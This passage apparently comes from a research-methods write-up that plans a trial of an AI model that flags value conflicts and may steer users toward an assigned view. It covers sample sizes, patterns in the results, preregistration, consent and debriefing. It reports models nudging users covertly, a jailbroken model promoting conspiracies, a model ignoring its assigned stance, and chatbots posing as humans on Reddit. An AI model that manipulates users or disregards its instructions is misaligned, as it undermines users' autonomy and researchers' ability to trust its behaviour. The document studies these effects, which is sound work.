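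n = 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0291) / 0.09² ≈ 131

Now suppose safeguards halve drift. With plain flags, 60% of users resolve the conflict in favour of the principle when the model favours it and 40% when the model opposes it. With safeguarded flags, the figures are 55% and 45%. Researchers have to compare a 20-point gap with a 10-point gap, which involves four groups:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.24 + 0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.10² ≈ 765 in each group

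That is 3,060 users in total. Detecting the 20-point gap by itself would take only about 95 users in each of two groups, or 190 in total. The larger trial costs about 16 times as much for two reasons:

- Each of the four percentages adds random error, so with the same total number of users, the difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of a single gap. Making up for that takes four times as many users.
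- The difference is 10 points instead of 20, and halving an effect again quadruples the number of users.

This is a general problem with interactions, which are differences between effects. The rule is the title of a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The required sample depends heavily on how much drift the safeguards remove. If they removed all of it, 192 users per group would be enough. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the same dependence holds in experiments generally, and the required sample rises fast when a second factor only reduces an effect instead of eliminating it.

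A trial with 131 users per flag arm would have only about 65 in each group. It could reliably detect only reductions in drift of at least 34 points, more than the 20 points that safeguards could remove. Researchers with a small budget should therefore treat their estimate of drift as exploratory.

With a large budget, they could put 765 users in each of the four flag groups and 400 in each control arm, for a total of 3,860. At the 58% rate, they would have to screen about 6,600 people. The control arms can be smaller because each is compared with a flag arm of 1,530 users. If about 40% of users change their view after a plain flag, 400 users per control arm are enough to detect a difference of about 8 points.

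The large trial would measure the reduction in unendorsed change to within about 2 points if everyone came back. But if 10% of each flag arm dropped out, the worst-case bounds would be 20 points apart no matter how many users started the trial. Once the trial has enough users to measure drift, further money is better spent on keeping them in it.

### Reading the results

The profile is most useful when the measures disagree. These are some of the patterns that safeguarded flags might produce:

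| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, high drift | Smooth steering | Whether approval falls when users see the instructions |
| High pressure, no drift, later approval | An uncomfortable but fair challenge | Whether the assistant repeatedly asked users to decide |
| High pressure, high drift, later disapproval | Pushing users toward the model's view | Which safeguards the assistant omitted |
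| Low pressure, and no more change than after a neutral chat | Safeguards that silence the flag | How many users refused to look at the conflict |
| Less unendorsed change than after plain flags, and as much endorsed change | Safeguards that work as intended | Whether the result holds for each of the six conflicts |
| Much change at first, little at three months, no drift | Forgetting, second thoughts or old habits | What users say about why they changed back |

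A safeguarded flag that changes nothing may still have been useful, because some users may have thought hard about their two statements and decided to leave the conflict open. Researchers can distinguish these users from those who never considered the conflict by asking everyone at two weeks to describe it in their own words. If most users in the safeguarded arm can't, the safeguards have probably made the flag too easy to ignore.

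Comparing the plain flag with the static form shows how much the assistant's replies add to reading the conflict.

Any pattern that includes "no drift" requires a precise estimate. The margin of error for the gap within one arm is about 5 points with 765 users per group but about 17 with 65, so researchers running a small trial could easily mistake smooth steering for an assistant that leaves people alone. Averages can also combine two patterns, for instance if the assistant presses hesitant users and steers trusting ones.

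### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers preregister a trial by filing a dated plan before they collect data, so that they can't choose the outcome or the analysis after seeing the results. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used guideline for reporting randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, which outcomes they specified in advance, whom each analysis includes, how they handled missing data and how they assessed harms.

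The plan should also cover intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what the measurements mean. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) recommends deciding beforehand how to handle them. In this trial, the most important one is a user refusing to look at the conflict. Users who refuse should stay in the analysis, because a company that adopts the safeguards will also have users who refuse.

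In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues ask researchers who use language models to also report the exact model version, settings and prompts, and whether the model retains information from earlier sessions. A name such as "ChatGPT" isn't enough, because it can refer to many models.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the problems that such rules address. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and the researchers randomised whether the model was told to argue for or against it. During the last experiment, Google upgraded the Gemini model that some participants were using. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed instructions to argue for the theory in only 21% of conversations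 and argued against it in most of the others. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

A model that ignored its assigned view like this would spoil the measurement of drift. Both versions would favour the same side, so the gap between them would be small even if users moved far toward the model's own view. Researchers should therefore test both versions with invented users before the trial. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), which is about experiments on models rather than people, recommends setting a rate of invalid outputs above which researchers discard a model and move on to the next eligible one. Here, researchers could replace any model that contradicts its assigned view in more than 5% of test conversations. Once the trial has begun, users should stay in the groups the computer assigned them to, as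 participants did in the main analysis of Costello and colleagues' last experiment.

### Consent and debriefing

Users may be on guard if the consent form tells them that the assistant will hold an assigned view about chicken, and the trial will then underestimate drift. But they can't properly consent if they are told nothing. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that the assistant may have instructions to hold a particular view, that it may be wrong, and that they will learn the details at the end. Shen and colleagues told participants that they would not describe every detail up front, to keep the results valid, and Costello and colleagues warned in their consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate. A general notice could still reduce drift a little, but it would do so in both flag arms.

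The trial should avoid the mistakes of a covert Reddit experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had chatbots pose as people on a debate forum, with invented backstories such as being a rape survivor. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that nobody on the forum had consented, and that the researchers later apologised and said they would not publish the results. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that researchers must tell participants about even low risks. In this trial, a flag about food could harm someone with an eating disorder, so users should be able to exclude topics beforehand.

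Researchers then have to debrief users by telling them what the study withheld. The American Psychological Association's code, which *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes, asks researchers to explain any deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection. Waiting three months can meet this requirement if researchers can't measure endorsement otherwise. They should email the explanation to users who drop out. But *Honesty in Human Subject Research* argues that nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened, so a debriefing doesn't make up for a misleading consent form.

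If the assistant makes up a figure about how chickens live, researchers should correct it within days, not after three months. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, found that a standard debriefing often fails on political topics. Misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points compared with harmless content, and the increase was still 8.4 points among people who had received a standard debriefing. A prompt, detailed correction worked much better when participants also had to confirm that they had seen false information. *Debriefing works* reports that belief in fake news stories had declined a week after a detailed debriefing.

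Researchers can use this method for facts but not for moral views, because making a user confirm that there is "no evidence" for her new view of chicken would be another attempt to change her mind.

Even a fair debriefing may affect whether users endorse a change. When Costello and colleagues' jailbroken model argued for a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose 13.6 points. A corrective conversation then lowered belief 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than at the start. Smith and colleagues asked people to rate a chatbot's advice before and after they learned its hidden aim, and the ratings fell in both groups.

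An informed review should produce some of that fall, because the instructions are relevant to whether a user accepts the influence. But a user may also disapprove because the debriefing made the assistant sound sinister. Researchers should show her the transcript and instructions without commentary, and ask whether she accepts the influence both before and after she reads the instructions. They can also show the instructions to a randomly chosen tenth of flag users at two weeks, then compare this tenth's views at three months with those of users who haven't seen the instructions yet. They should leave this tenth out of the primary comparison. Doing so won't bias the comparison, because the tenth is chosen at random.

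Users should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing, but those who feel duped are the most likely to do so. Researchers should therefore report how many users withdrew from each arm and treat their data as missing in the worst-case bounds.

The debriefing should end with an offer to revisit the conflict. A user who accepts could read the best case for each of the four resolutions, written by people who chose that resolution, or talk to an assistant that holds the opposite view. She should be free to ignore the offer, and researchers should not record what she decides. Users who had the neutral chat may not know that their answers conflict, so researchers should ask whether they want to know before telling them.
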